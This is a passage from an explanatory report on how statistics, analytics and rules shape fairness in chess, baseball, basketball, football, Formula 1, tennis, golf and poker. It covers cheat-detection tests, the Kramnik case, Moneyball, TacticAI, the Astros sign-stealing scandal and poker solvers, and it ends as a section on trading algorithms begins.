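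Turk and Polson tried the test on simulated players over matches of up to 60 games, with 40 moves analysed in each. It flagged none of 400 honest players. It caught 98 percent of the cheats who had the heaviest simulated help, half of them within about 14 games. It caught 46 percent of those with moderate help and less than 3 percent of those with slight help.

They also varied the number of assisted moves over a 40-game match. The test caught every cheat when an engine supplied half of a player's moves, 79 percent when it supplied 12 out of 40, and almost none when it supplied only a handful. This is a serious limitation, because a single engine move at the right moment can greatly improve a player's chances.

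The limit applies to any test based on the quality of moves. In the earlier example with 200 positions, seven assisted moves could add at most seven matches, or one standard deviation, and luck often produces differences of that size. A low z-score is therefore poor evidence of innocence. For instance, Regan's system did not flag Hans Niemann's 2022 win against Carlsen, but it probably couldn't have detected one or two assisted moves in that game.

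The new test probably looks better in the simulations than it would in practice. Turk and Polson programmed their cheats to show the pattern the test detects, and real cheats may behave differently. The test flagged 0.3 percent of their "Carlsen-level" honest players, but these were also simulated, using published averages instead of Carlsen's games.

The permitted error rate is also much higher than FIDE's. If officials monitored 10,000 honest players, a 1 percent limit would allow up to 100 false flags. A stricter limit would slow the test down. Turk and Polson estimate the number of games needed as

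n ≈ log(1/α) / c

where α is the permitted false-flag rate and c is the average growth of the logarithm of the score per game. For the heaviest help, c is 0.313, so a 1 percent limit requires about 15 games. Matching the error rate at FIDE's online threshold would take about 37 games, and matching the over-the-board rate about 48. Most tournaments are far shorter than that.

Turk and Polson recommend combining their test with Regan's, because the two detect different patterns. They also warn against treating the result as a verdict. The comparison games have to reflect the player's current strength, which is again a problem with fast-improving juniors.

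### The Kramnik case

Other players can also raise false suspicions. In November 2023, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45½ out of 46 in online blitz games was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. According to Turk and Polson, Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A separate analysis co-written by Polson estimated the probability that he had not cheated at about 99.6 percent.

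A long winning streak is much less surprising when the player has played many games. Suppose the chance of such a streak in any 46 games is one in 10,000. A player with 23,000 games has 500 separate stretches of that length, so the chance of at least one such streak is about 5 percent. Counting overlapping stretches would raise that chance. Choosing weak opponents also makes long streaks more likely.

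In July 2026 FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years over public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The second year was suspended for a three-year probation period. The commission also ordered 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. According to FIDE, the violations included bullying, psychological abuse, unjustified public accusations and failure to cooperate with the Fair Play Commission's investigation. The ethics commission dismissed other charges, including dishonesty and harming FIDE's reputation.

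The ruling did not settle whether Kramnik's statistical method was sound, because he had not fully disclosed it. The decision was based on how he had made the accusations and how they had affected the players. FIDE also uses statistics against players, but it sets its thresholds in advance and keeps investigations confidential until they are complete. A player it clears may therefore never face the suspicion and harm that a public accusation brings before anyone has checked the evidence.

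FIDE had already made its rule on accusations more specific. According to its *Table of Changes* (2024), the old rule classed false accusations as an abuse of freedom of expression but did not define them. The new rule covers any allegation, public or private, made without acceptable grounds for reasonable suspicion. Players may still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during an event, which matters because opponents sometimes notice behaviour that a statistical test would miss, as they did in the Shevchenko case.

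Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations, according to Алешин's *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). FIDE had named its own Appeal Chamber as the next step, but on 16 July Life.ru's *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026) described an appeal to CAS. It is unclear whether he filed one appeal or two, and no ruling seems to have been published by early December.

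### Complaints about the searches

Physical searches avoid some of the problems of statistics, but they burden every honest player they involve. In *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* (Pein, April 2025), the organiser and columnist argued that FIDE had given the Fair Play Commission too much power over arbiters. He reported that a group of senior arbiters, who between them had been chief arbiters of at least five world championship matches, had complained to the FIDE Council. Thirteen tournament organisers had also written to say that the extra cost and trouble discouraged them from holding FIDE events.

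Pein also published a letter from Nigel Povah, who managed England's senior teams, about the World Senior Team Championships in Prague. Povah wrote that officials had searched two players for about 30 minutes after a 15-move draw. He had also heard second-hand that staff had in effect strip-searched a woman who had won her first four games. An anonymous arbiter described long queues and searches of pockets and wallets, and said the rules had prevented some players from using hearing aids.

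Pein is not a neutral witness, since he writes of his contempt for Garrett and recounts a shouting match with him. But the letters suggest that the discontent went well beyond one columnist. They also show a burden on honest players that is easy to overlook when setting a checking rate. If 1 in 1,000 players at a senior event cheats, an average of 999 in every 1,000 random searches will be of honest players.

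Pein wanted arbiters to run events again, with a separate commission to focus on technological threats. Garrett had argued in 2022 that arbiters and fair play officers do different jobs and that important events need specialists. Both arguments have some merit, since an arbiter already knows the players and the hall but may not know how to find a hidden transmitter.

In early 2025, FIDE replaced Garrett with Andrew Howie as chairman and promised better detection tools and smoother cooperation with arbiters (FIDE, *Fair Play Commission leadership update*). In March, the Council set up a working group on penalties for fair play violations (FIDE, 2026). After more criticism online, FIDE said in December that claims that the commission refused to cooperate with arbiters were unfounded, and promised another consultation on how the two groups should divide their work. It did not address the individual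 complaints from Prague. The following month, the heads of the arbiters', rules and fair play commissions met in Amsterdam, where FIDE's president called for close cooperation and clearly defined responsibilities (FIDE, *Strengthening chess integrity*, 2026).

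## Did analytics help poor teams or rich ones?

Baseball and basketball teams can openly hire statisticians to decide which players to buy and which tactics to use, a practice known as analytics. Analytics became famous as a way for poor teams to beat rich ones, but rich teams can hire statisticians too.

### Oakland and the price of a walk

In 2002 the Oakland Athletics won 103 of 162 games with one of the lowest payrolls in Major League Baseball (MLB). Michael Lewis's 2003 book *Moneyball* credited general manager Billy Beane, who used statistical analysis to find good players whom other teams undervalued.

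The best-known bargain was a batter who earned many walks. A batter who resists swinging at four bad pitches walks to first base, which helps the team almost as a hit does. The traditional measure of a batter, batting average, is hits divided by at-bats, and walks don't count in either number. On-base percentage includes them:

on-base percentage = (hits + walks + times hit by a pitch) / (at-bats + walks + times hit by a pitch + sacrifice flies)

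Suppose two players each come to bat 600 times. The first has 165 hits in 550 at-bats and 50 walks, for a batting average of .300 and an on-base percentage of .358. The second has 135 hits in 500 at-bats and 100 walks, for .270 and .392. The second player reaches base 20 more times, but a team that looks only at batting averages will pay more for the first.

Oakland also had three star pitchers, who hardly feature in the *Moneyball* story. In a podcast from MIT Sloan Management Review, the analyst Ben Alamar argued that cheap hitters left Oakland enough money to keep the pitchers. Oakland's success also went beyond one lucky season. *Playing-Side Analytics in Team Sports* (Foster, O'Reilly and Naidu, 2021) ranked the 30 teams by their averages from 1998 to 2010, and Oakland had the sixth-lowest payroll and the sixth-most wins.

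### How the market caught up

If *Moneyball* was right, other teams should have started paying more for walks once they knew walks were undervalued. The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer tested this by comparing how much each batting skill contributed to wins with how much it added to a player's salary. In a 2006 article, they found that teams underpaid for on-base percentage relative to power hitting from 2000 to 2003, and that this reversed abruptly in 2004. They extended the data to 1986–2006 in *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency* (2007). They again found that the salary reward for walks jumped in 2004, but by 2006 it had fallen back to its 2003 level.

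Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, repeated the test with data up to 2012. They ran two regressions on the same skills:

team's winning percentage − 0.5 = β₁ × walk rate + β₂ × batting average + β₃ × power

log of player's salary = b₁ × walk rate + b₂ × batting average + b₃ × power + controls

Power is the average number of bases per hit. In the first equation, each skill is the team's figure minus its opponents'. If teams paid only for wins, the ratio b₁/b₃ would equal β₁/β₃.

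| Period | Walk rate relative to power, in wins | Walk rate relative to power, in pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985–1997 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| 1998–2002 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| 2003–2007 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 2008–2012 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

In 1998–2002, a rise of 0.01 in walk rate helped a team as much as 0.071 extra bases per hit, but it raised a player's pay only as much as 0.019 extra bases per hit. By 2008–2012, the two figures were about equal. Some of the earlier gap may not have been a mistake, since teams may pay extra for home runs because fans enjoy them.

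Baumer and Zimbalist think the change was gradual, though the book may have sped it up. They also think teams overpaid for walks for a few years after 2003, but the later decline in the reward for walks is well within the margin of error.

Free agents should provide the best evidence because they can sign with any team, while many other players have salaries set by their club or by old contracts. Studies of free agents disagree, however. Holmes, Simmons and Berri found in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market* that free agents' new contracts did not follow on-base percentage more closely after 2003. Baseball Prospectus describes another study in which on-base percentage began to predict free agents' pay more consistently from 2003. Rivals therefore probably copied Oakland's idea and removed the bargain, but this is not certain.

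Oakland kept winning on a low payroll through the 2010s, so it must have had other advantages by then. Foster and colleagues note that clubs now keep most of their new methods secret. But rivals can see the tactics a club uses on the field, and they soon copied some of them, including defensive positioning that baseball later restricted.

### Analysts and wins in the NBA

*The Effect of Basketball Analytics Investment* (Wang, Sarker and Hosoi, 2025) tested whether analysts help teams win, using data on all 30 National Basketball Association (NBA) teams over 12 seasons, starting in 2009–10. The teams had 11 analysts in total at the start and 132 in October 2022.

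The main regression resembles the one Gaessler and Piezunka used for chess computers, with a baseline αᵢ for each team and an effect γₜ for each season:

wins of team i in season t = αᵢ + γₜ + β × analysts + controls

Economists call this a two-way fixed effects model. It controls for payroll, player and coach experience, changes of coach, how much of the previous season's team remained, injuries, and away games on consecutive days.

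The estimate of β was 1.25 wins per analyst. By the same model, an extra win cost about $9.3 million in player salaries. These estimates imply that analysts are a much cheaper way to win than players, but both are imprecise. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 2.3 wins per analyst, and the salary cost of a win could be from $5 million to more than $150 million.

The result also depends on the model. Without the team and season effects, there was no clear relationship between analysts and wins. Including a season shortened by a labour dispute raised the p-value to 0.059, just above the usual threshold for significance. The researchers found no significant effect on how far teams got in the playoffs.

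Better-run teams may also hire more analysts. The model accounts for this if a team is well run throughout the period, but not if its management improves partway through. A new owner might hire five analysts, a better general manager and better medical staff in the same summer, and the model would attribute much of the team's improvement to the analysts. The website that supplied the headcounts also includes some executives known for using data, so hiring a gifted team president can count as hiring an analyst. A more convincing test would need an outside event that gave only some teams analysts, just as the Iron Curtain left only some players with access to chess computers.

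Even if the estimate is right, it applies to a team that hires an analyst when its rivals don't. If they all hire one, the gains cancel out. The average team went from 0.4 analysts to 4.4 and still won half its games. Alamar similarly argues that, now that every team uses analytics, it is easier to see that neglecting it causes losses than that using it brings wins.

### What money can buy

Analysts cost far less than star players, so a poor team can afford a large staff. Foster and colleagues cite counts of 44 analysts in MLB in 2009, 75 in 2012 and 156 in 2016. Using a broader definition, they counted 396 in the clubs' 2020 media guides. The Tampa Bay Rays, who had the lowest average payroll rank from 2011 to 2019, employed the most, with 28. The much richer New York Yankees had 22, as did the Texas Rangers. These numbers are rough because clubs choose how much to disclose.

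However, rich clubs can hire away the people who make a poor club's system work. Andrew Friedman ran the Rays' front office for nine years before joining the wealthy Los Angeles Dodgers in 2014. People often called this "The Rays with money", according to TSN's *How Los Angeles Dodgers, Tampa Bay Rays spend to win*. In 2020 the Dodgers beat the Rays in the World Series with a payroll almost four times as large. They won the title again in 2024 and in 2025, when they spent $515 million on payroll and luxury tax (Fox Sports' *Dodgers Shattered MLB Spending Record in 2025 at $515 million*). Their 2025 payroll alone was five times that of the Miami Marlins, the lowest spenders.

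If analytics mainly helped rich teams, payroll should have become a better predictor of wins. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Moneyball* (2011) argued that it had, because once everyone can identify good players, the richest team buys them. It reported that payroll explained 2.2 percent of the variation in winning percentage from 1986 to 1993 and 27.1 percent from 2004 to 2006. But Baumer and Zimbalist, using official payroll figures, found no lasting increase. Payroll explained 17 percent of the variation in 1985–1997, 30 percent in 1998–2002, 26 percent in 2003–2007 and 17 percent again in 2008–2012. Foster and colleagues found that the correlation between teams' average payroll and win ranks fell from 0.70 in 1998–2010 to 0.35 in 2011–2019.

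So higher spending did not lead to wins more reliably as analytics spread, at least until 2019. The gap in resources may have grown since then for reasons unrelated to analytics. MLB's *Breaking down team payroll disparity in MLB* reports that clubs that lost their local cable deals now get about half as much from the replacements, while the Dodgers kept their lucrative deal.

Football has no comparable public count of analysts, but two English clubs are often cited as its equivalents of Oakland. Matthew Benham of Brentford and Tony Bloom of Brighton made their money in betting, and their clubs have used private statistical models to find undervalued players. Both clubs reached the Premier League on modest budgets. Their advantage may last longer than one in baseball, because a private model is harder to copy than a published idea like on-base percentage, and football is harder to analyse,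 since goals are rare and much depends on players away from the ball. But two successful clubs are weak evidence, because nobody counts the clubs whose models failed.

### Did leagues become less balanced?

Competitive balance means how evenly matched the teams in a league are. One common measure, the Noll–Scully ratio, compares the spread of teams' wins with the spread that luck alone would produce:

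ratio = standard deviation of wins / (√n / 2)

where n is the number of games each team plays. The bottom part is the standard deviation if every game were a coin toss. Suppose four teams play 36 games each and win 24, 20, 16 and 12. The standard deviation of their wins is 4.5, and luck alone would produce 3, so the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of about 1 is what equal teams would produce.

In the data used by Wang, Sarker and Hosoi, the standard deviation of wins is 12.24. Luck alone would produce about 4.5 over an 82-game season, so the NBA's ratio is roughly 2.7. The ratio rises over a longer season because luck averages out, so this doesn't prove that the NBA is less balanced than the invented league. If the invented league's four teams kept the same abilities but played 144 games each, their ratio would be about 2.4.

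*When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* (Li, Xu and Hu, 2026) avoids some of these problems by estimating teams' abilities from individual match results. It covers 25 Premier League seasons up to 2019/20 and finds that the league became less equal from 2005/06 and returned to its earlier level only in 2010/11. New owners and broadcasting money seem likelier causes than analytics, which few football clubs used seriously that early. The NBA switched back and forth between more and less balanced periods, with no lasting shift, even though its teams employed 12 times as many analysts by 2022.

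MLB says it has a balance problem and blames the gap in money between teams (*Baseball's competitive balance issue, explained*). It compares itself unfavourably with leagues that cap payrolls, but it stands to gain from that argument because a cap would also hold down players' pay.

### AI advice on corner kicks

Newer systems recommend tactics directly. The best known is TacticAI, which Google DeepMind developed with Liverpool Football Club for corner kicks. Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2023), in *TacticAI*, trained and tested it on 7,176 Premier League corners. It treats the 22 players as points in a network and uses their positions, movement, height and weight to predict who will touch the ball first. It then estimates the chance of a shot:

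P(shot) = Σ P(shot | player i touches first) × P(player i touches first)

Finally, it suggests how one team could change its players' positions and movement to make a shot more or less likely. Coaches would use this to prepare, since teams usually settle corner routines before the match.

Five experts from Liverpool, the club that helped build the system, compared 50 of these suggestions with the real set-ups and preferred the suggestion in 45 cases. The experts were three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant. Their preference shows that the suggestions look sensible to professionals, but the study doesn't show whether they win games, because no team tried them in a match as part of it.

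TacticAI's own predictor estimated that changing the defenders' set-up would reduce the average chance of a shot from 75 to 69 percent, and that changing the attackers' would raise it from 18 to 31 percent. These estimates assume the other team does not react. The predictor was also trained on the same corner kicks as the model that made the suggestions, so both could make the same mistakes.

Kang (2026), in *Monte Carlo Pass Search for Setpieces*, simulates about 180 alternative deliveries for each corner or free kick, including how all 22 players would respond. When one model both chose the best delivery and scored it, the estimated gain was 0.014 expected goals per set piece, but it was only 0.004 when a separate model was used for scoring. With a better set of models and independent scoring, Kang estimates a gain of 0.0085, or about 1.4 goals per team over a season. The data cover only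 30 Italian matches, and a club would need several seasons of data before relying on the system.

A gain of 1.4 goals would be valuable but very hard to confirm. By Kang's figures, a team's roughly 160 deliveries produce about five goals a season, and luck alone typically moves that total by two goals in either direction. A club could therefore follow good advice for a whole season and still score less often than before.

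Clubs are adopting such tools anyway. The Irish Times' *Computer-generated corners?* (2026) reports that many teams are turning to AI after Arsenal's success with set pieces last season. *TacEleven* (2025) extends the idea to open play, with one model generating tactics from written instructions and another choosing among them. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the Brazilian club Palmeiras became the first to use TacticAI for open play, where it forecasts movement up to eight seconds ahead. Rich leagues have a head start because Wang, Veličković and colleagues needed detailed tracking data that providers supply only for top leagues.

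## How have sports and poker limited advice, data and computing?

Football coaches may use any software to plan corner kicks. Several other sports restrict the advice competitors receive during play, the data they carry or the computing they use beforehand.

### Radio, coaches and putting maps

In Formula 1, engineers in the pits see far more data about the car than the driver does. The sport's governing body, the FIA, had a rule that drivers must drive "alone and unaided", but teams still gave them plenty of advice by radio. In 2014 the FIA told teams that any message about the performance of the car or driver would break this rule. Formula 1's *FIA revises radio ban to driver performance only* reports that the FIA soon limited the ban to messages about the driver's own performance, partly because a wider ban was too complex to introduce at short notice.

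In 2016, the FIA tried again to limit what teams could tell drivers, this time by listing the messages that were still allowed. According to RaceFans, teams could no longer help drivers improve their lap times, understand their tyres or get the most out of the car. Formula 1's *Good to talk?* describes the aim as stopping teams from coaching drivers from the pit wall.

Officials could easily check this by listening to the radio, but separating coaching from help with a faulty car was harder. At the British Grand Prix, stewards dropped Nico Rosberg from second to third because his team had told him how to save his gearbox. At the next race, they penalised Jenson Button after his team gave him information about his brakes (Motorsport Week, 2016). Button's brakes were close to failing, and he called the regulations "stupid", according to Autosport's *Formula 1's radio restrictions to be lifted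 from German GP*.

The FIA lifted nearly all the restrictions that July, about halfway through the season. Teams still had to stay silent from the start of the formation lap until the start of the race. Performance Racing Industry's *F1 Restrictions On Radio Messages Lifted* quotes the FIA as saying that the teams and the commercial rights holder had asked for the change. In return, teams had to give the rights holder full access to their radio messages. Bernie Ecclestone, who ran the commercial side, had complained that the lack of radio traffic was bad for television. The ban probably failed because the penalties looked unfair and viewers liked hearing the advice.

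Tennis has gone from banning advice to allowing it. After trials that began in 2017, the International Tennis Federation (ITF) changed its rules from January 2025 to let coaches advise players from the stands (ITF's *Off-court coaching to be allowed from 2025* (2024)). Organisers have to give permission, and ITF's *Rules of Tennis 2025 Amendments* forbids coaching while a point is in progress. The ITF said the change would make tennis fairer and perhaps more entertaining. It may be fairer to players who obeyed the old ban while others took secret signals from their coaches. But it also gives an edge to players who can afford a good travelling coach, particularly if that coach has live data.

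Taylor Fritz, then ranked sixth in the world, objected that coaching would spoil the strategic and mental contest between two players (Nukta's *Fritz unhappy with ITF decision to allow off-court coaching*). Supervision is still an issue at junior events. ITF's *Off-Court Coaching Procedures* (2026) allows coaching at the two lowest grades it covers only in rounds with chair umpires.

In golf, the dispute was about detailed paper maps of the slopes on each green, which many professionals carried by 2018 to help them judge how a putt would curve. The governing bodies first proposed limiting the maps to slopes steeper than 4 percent. After six weeks of study, they dropped this limit and restricted the form of the maps instead, according to Golf Digest's *USGA/R&A ease back on limits to green-reading materials* (2018).

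Since January 2022, organisers of top events have had the stricter option of limiting players to an approved yardage book with minimal detail about the greens (USGA (2021)). According to USGA's *Restricting the Use of Green-Reading Materials (Model Local Rule G-11)*, the purpose is for players to read greens using "only their eye and feel". An official can easily see whether a player has the right book, but players may still add some handwritten notes, and it is hard to tell whether a note comes from a practice putt or a banned map. The rule also covers only what players use during a round, so they can study a more detailed map the night before and remember what they can.

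### Formula 1's caps on testing and simulation

Formula 1 also limits preparation. Teams develop a car's shape by testing scale models in a wind tunnel and simulating the airflow on computers. Without limits, the richest team could test more shapes than its rivals. The operational regulations in the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026) cap both activities and allow more of each to teams lower in the championship.

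The year has six testing periods of about eight to ten weeks each. In each period, the champions get 70 percent of a standard allowance. The share rises by five percentage points for each place below first, up to 115 percent for teams in tenth or lower and for new teams. The previous season's final standings set the shares for the first three periods, and the current standings set them for the last three.

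| Limit per testing period | First place | Tenth or lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 92 |
| Hours of tunnel use | 280 | 460 |
| New shapes simulated | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| Computing, in millions of units | 4.2 | 6.9 |

The last team therefore gets 64 percent more of everything than the champions. A unit of computing is one processor core running for an hour at 1 gigahertz. With 3-gigahertz cores, the champions could keep about 1,040 running throughout an eight-week period, and the last team about 1,710.

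Teams report their testing within 14 days of the end of each period. They must photograph every wind-tunnel run and store the simulated shapes for two years, and the FIA arranges independent inspections. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowance. For example, a team with a limit of 320 runs that makes 325 may make at most 270 in the next period. Teams may use only computers available to all their rivals, and they may not share their test data.

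The regulations explicitly count any use of machine learning or AI on simulation results as part of a restricted simulation, but the computing cap covers only the program that solves the airflow equations. On a plain reading, a team could train an AI model on its own past results without using up its computing allowance, although other parts of the rules might still limit what it did with the model. Such a model could help the team choose which 1,400 shapes to simulate. That would make each simulation more useful, so the team with the best model might gain an advantage that the caps don't cover.

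The caps are a direct response to an arms race, meant to control costs and limit the escalation of aerodynamic work. Competitive balance is a separate objective, listed in the general provisions of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026).

It is unclear whether the sliding scale has improved that balance. The scale began in 2021, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*. Formula 1 also introduced a cost cap that year and redesigned the cars a year later, so simply comparing results before and after 2021 can't isolate the scale's effect. The cost cap limits most spending to the same amount for every team, while the testing limits vary with championship position and apply even to a team with money left over.

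Individual teams provide mixed evidence that extra testing helps weaker teams catch up. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, although for most of that year it had less than the usual 70 percent, because the FIA had cut its testing as a penalty for breaking the cost cap. McLaren finished fifth in 2022, which gave it more testing than the leaders, and won the teams' title in 2024. The extra testing may have helped, but McLaren also changed its management and opened a new wind tunnel. It won again in 2025 despite its smaller allowance, and GPblog's *2026 wind tunnel allocation time* lists it at 70 percent for the start of 2026. The scale probably helps weaker teams a little, but a team with better ideas can win with far fewer tests.

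### Baseball's limits on the shift

A sport can also allow the advice but ban the tactic it recommends. Baseball teams moved their fielders to where data showed each batter tended to hit the ball, a tactic called the shift. Against a left-handed batter, a team would often put three of its four infielders on the right side of the field. By 2022 teams were shifting for about a third of all batters.

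Since 2023, the rules have required two infielders to stand on each side of second base, and all four to keep their feet within the infield, until the pitcher releases the ball. Umpires can see a violation directly. If they call one, the batting team can take either the result of the play or an extra ball in the batter's favour.

| Season | Batting average | Average on balls in play |
| --- | --- | --- |
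| 2022, before the limits | .243 | .290 |
| 2023 | .248 | .297 |
| 2024 | .243 | .291 |

The average on balls in play leaves out home runs and strikeouts, so it is the better measure of what fielders can prevent. It rose by seven points in 2023, or about one extra hit per team every six games, given about 25 such balls per team per game. Baseball also introduced a pitch clock and larger bases that year, which may explain part of the rise. The rise was almost gone by 2024, possibly because teams had found better positions within the new limits. The rule clearly changed where fielders stand, but its effect on hitting seems to have been small.

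Baseball's shift limits make some preparation less useful, as shuffling the starting position does in chess. The effect is smaller in baseball because analysts can still tell each fielder where to stand within the permitted area.

### The Houston Astros' stolen signs

Before each pitch, the catcher traditionally uses hand signals to tell the pitcher whether to throw a fastball or a slower pitch. Opponents are allowed to try to decode these signs, but MLB forbids them to use electronic equipment to do so during a game. In 2018 the Boston Red Sox's video operator was allowed to give players information about signs before games, but broke the rules by using live video to update it during games (MLB's *Commissioner decision on Red Sox investigation* (2020)).

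The Houston Astros went much further in 2017, the year they won the World Series. According to MLB's *Statement of the Commissioner*, they installed a monitor by their dugout that showed live video of the opposing catcher. Players decoded the signs and banged on a trash can to warn the batter of an off-speed pitch, while no bang generally meant a fastball.

In September 2017 MLB fined the Red Sox for sending signs to a smart watch and warned every club that it would punish further violations more severely. The Astros kept stealing signs through the play-offs. MLB began its full investigation only in November 2019, after the former Astros pitcher Mike Fiers described the scheme to The Athletic.

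MLB fined the club $5 million, the most its constitution allowed, and took away its first- and second-round draft picks for two years. It suspended general manager Jeff Luhnow and field manager A.J. Hinch until after the 2020 World Series, and the club then fired both. MLB punished no players, although most of the team's regular batters had taken part. It said it could not determine each player's share of the blame, and it had already announced that it would hold managers responsible. In inspection-game terms, the players gained most from cheating but faced almost no official penalty.

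MLB also began to monitor the phone line between the video room and the dugout, and from the 2018 play-offs it placed its own observers in the video rooms. In 2022 it introduced an encrypted device called PitchCom. The catcher presses a button and the pitcher hears the chosen pitch through a receiver in his cap, so there are no finger signs for a camera to record. Batters can still look for clues in how the pitcher holds or throws the ball.

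### How much did the stolen signs help?

Estimates of how much the warnings helped batters depend heavily on the method. *Bang the Can Slowly* (Elmore and Matthews, 2020) found that batters' odds of swinging fell by about 27 percent after a bang. When they did swing at an off-speed pitch, their odds of contact rose by about 80 percent, and they hit the ball about 2.4 miles per hour harder. A correct warning seems to have helped a lot.

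But batters also had to interpret silence, which was supposed to mean a fastball. Baseball Prospectus' *The Banging Scheme Hurt the Astros as Much as It Helped Them* used recordings of more than 8,000 pitches from 58 home games, in which an Astros fan had marked the bangs by ear. After a bang, 93 percent of pitches were off-speed, as signalled, but only 65 percent were fastballs after silence. The Astros' slugging percentage, the average number of bases per at-bat, was .503 when the signal was right and .385 when it was wrong, compared with .478 over the season.

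Compared with the season average, batters gained 25 points after a correct signal and lost 93 after a wrong one, so signals had to be right nearly four times in five to help overall. This threshold is rough, because the season average includes pitches with signals, but it suggests that the bangs were accurate enough to help and that silence was too often wrong. Baseball Prospectus estimated a net effect of about zero. That may be too low, because it counted silence before an off-speed pitch as a wrong signal, even when batters may have known that nobody had cracked the code.

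Chernulich, Gauriot and Wooders (2026), in *The Value of Strategic Unpredictability*, reached a very different result. In their simplified model, a batter who prepares for a fastball and gets one reaches base 30 percent of the time. If he had prepared for an off-speed pitch, the figure is 23.7 percent. The pitcher throws 55.3 percent fastballs, which is the mix that leaves the batter nothing to gain from favouring one guess. If the batter learns the pitch in advance, his chance of reaching base rises by

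0.553 × (0.300 − 0.237) ≈ 0.035

or from about 0.266 to 0.301. Chernulich and colleagues chose the numbers in this model to match the improvement they had estimated for the Astros, so the model illustrates the estimate but doesn't test it.

The estimate compares the Astros' change in hitting between 2014–2016 and 2017 with that of other teams, using difference-in-differences, as the study of chess computers did. The Astros' on-base percentage rose by 0.033 more than other teams' and their slugging percentage by 0.057 more. Chernulich and colleagues convert these gains into 194 extra runs and, at ten runs per win, 19 extra wins.

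That is probably far too high. The trash can was in Houston, but the Astros' batting improved at least as much in away games. In the preferred model, on-base percentage rose 0.052 away and about 0.013 at home, but the difference is not statistically significant. Chernulich and colleagues suggest that the Astros also stole signs away from home, which is possible, since the team had other ways of passing them on. But better coaching or players in their prime would also improve batting everywhere. The Astros won 101 games in 2017 and 107 in 2019, a season in which MLB found no violations.

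Gies College of Business' *Research on Houston Astros scandal* (2024) describes a study by Downs, Somaya and Mahoney that also compared home and away games. If the scheme worked, the Astros' batting advantage at home should have grown, but it did not. The researchers suggest that some players may have refused to take part, opponents may have changed their signs, and listening for bangs may have disrupted the batters' routine. Some Astros players told MLB that they found the scheme more distracting than useful.

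Other estimates lie in between. FanGraphs' *How Much Did the Red Sox Benefit from Their Sign-Stealing Scheme?* mentions about five extra wins for the Astros, while Stitzel, Mattson and Pjesky estimated at least two or three and possibly as many as 15. A few extra wins seems most plausible, because the bangs clearly helped on some pitches but the team's home results did not stand out.

### What a poker solver computes

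Poker players need to be unpredictable for the same reason that pitchers do. A solver is a program that calculates how often to bet, call or fold with each possible hand so that an opponent can't profit from any pattern.

Suppose the pot contains 100 chips and all the cards are out. One player bets 100, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent has to pay 100 for a chance to win 200. If a share x of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

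200x − 100(1 − x)

which is zero when x = 1/3. The bettor should therefore bluff one time in three. By similar reasoning, the opponent should call half the time, because a bluff then wins 100 as often as it loses 100. If the bettor bluffed half the time instead, an opponent who always called would gain an average of 50 chips per bet.

Real hands have several rounds of betting and many possible cards, so a solver finds the answer by trial and error. It starts with arbitrary strategies for both players and plays them against each other. At each decision it calculates how much better the alternatives would have done, then chooses the better ones more often. After many repetitions, neither player can gain much by changing strategy. With two players, such a strategy breaks even or better on average against any opponent, if both play each position equally often. This isn't guaranteed with more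 than two players. A player who spots an opponent's mistakes can also often win more by departing from the solver's strategy.

Poker players may study with solvers at home, and many professionals do. They can't memorise the answers for every combination of cards and bets, so they learn general patterns and must apply them under pressure. A solver at the table would remove most of that difficulty. Poker's old principle of "one player to a hand" forbids asking a friend for advice, and a ban on live solver use extends it to machines.

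### The laptop at the 2024 World Series of Poker

Jonathan Tamayo won the 2024 main event of the World Series of Poker (WSOP) and its $10 million first prize. During the final, he often went over to look at a laptop used by his friend Dominik Nitsche, a top professional who also develops poker training software. It is unclear what was on the screen, according to Card Player's *Contracts and Poker*. The rule at the time banned players from using charts or poker information tools "while involved in a hand", so advice between hands may have been legal even if it came from a solver.

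This left little difference between preparation and live advice. A player could lose a hand, check the solver's answer and use it against the same opponent a few minutes later.

For 2025, the World Series of Poker (WSOP) banned everyone in the tournament room, including spectators, from using charts, apps, "artificial intelligence" or other electronic help that could give a player an edge. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that spectators may not coach players, and that players must put away all electronic devices when only three tables remain. WSOP executive Jack Effel compared this to taking a test without notes.

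The rule is hard to enforce before a tournament is down to its last three tables. Officials can't easily tell why a spectator is using a phone, according to a commentary in Card Player, and it is unclear whether the ban covers paper charts. In Card Player's *What's The Rule On Electronic Devices At The Poker Table?*, the law professor Scott Burnham notes that players may still use the Caesars sports betting app during a hand, so a player caught looking at a phone can claim to have been betting on baseball.

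Statistics would help less to detect cheating in poker than in chess, where officials can compare a player's moves with an engine's. A solver often recommends calling half the time and folding half the time, so either choice fits its advice. Investigators would need many similar hands to see whether a player's frequencies were suspiciously accurate, and even then the player might have studied well. A ban on devices at the last three tables is much easier to enforce and covers the stage with the largest prizes.

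## What did faster trading algorithms do to markets and to rival traders?

Algorithms accounted for about 15 percent of trading in US shares in 2003 and an estimated 70 to 80 percent in 2023. They have probably made trading cheaper for most investors, but the fastest firms spend heavily to beat each other by millionths of a second.

### One race for a stale price

Most exchanges run a continuous order book, a list of the prices at which traders currently offer to buy or sell. A market maker posts both kinds of offer and earns the spread between their prices. If a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 each and to sell 1,000 at £10.01, an investor who wants to trade at once gets a price 1p worse than the midpoint of £10.00. That penny per share is the market maker's reward for always being ready to trade.

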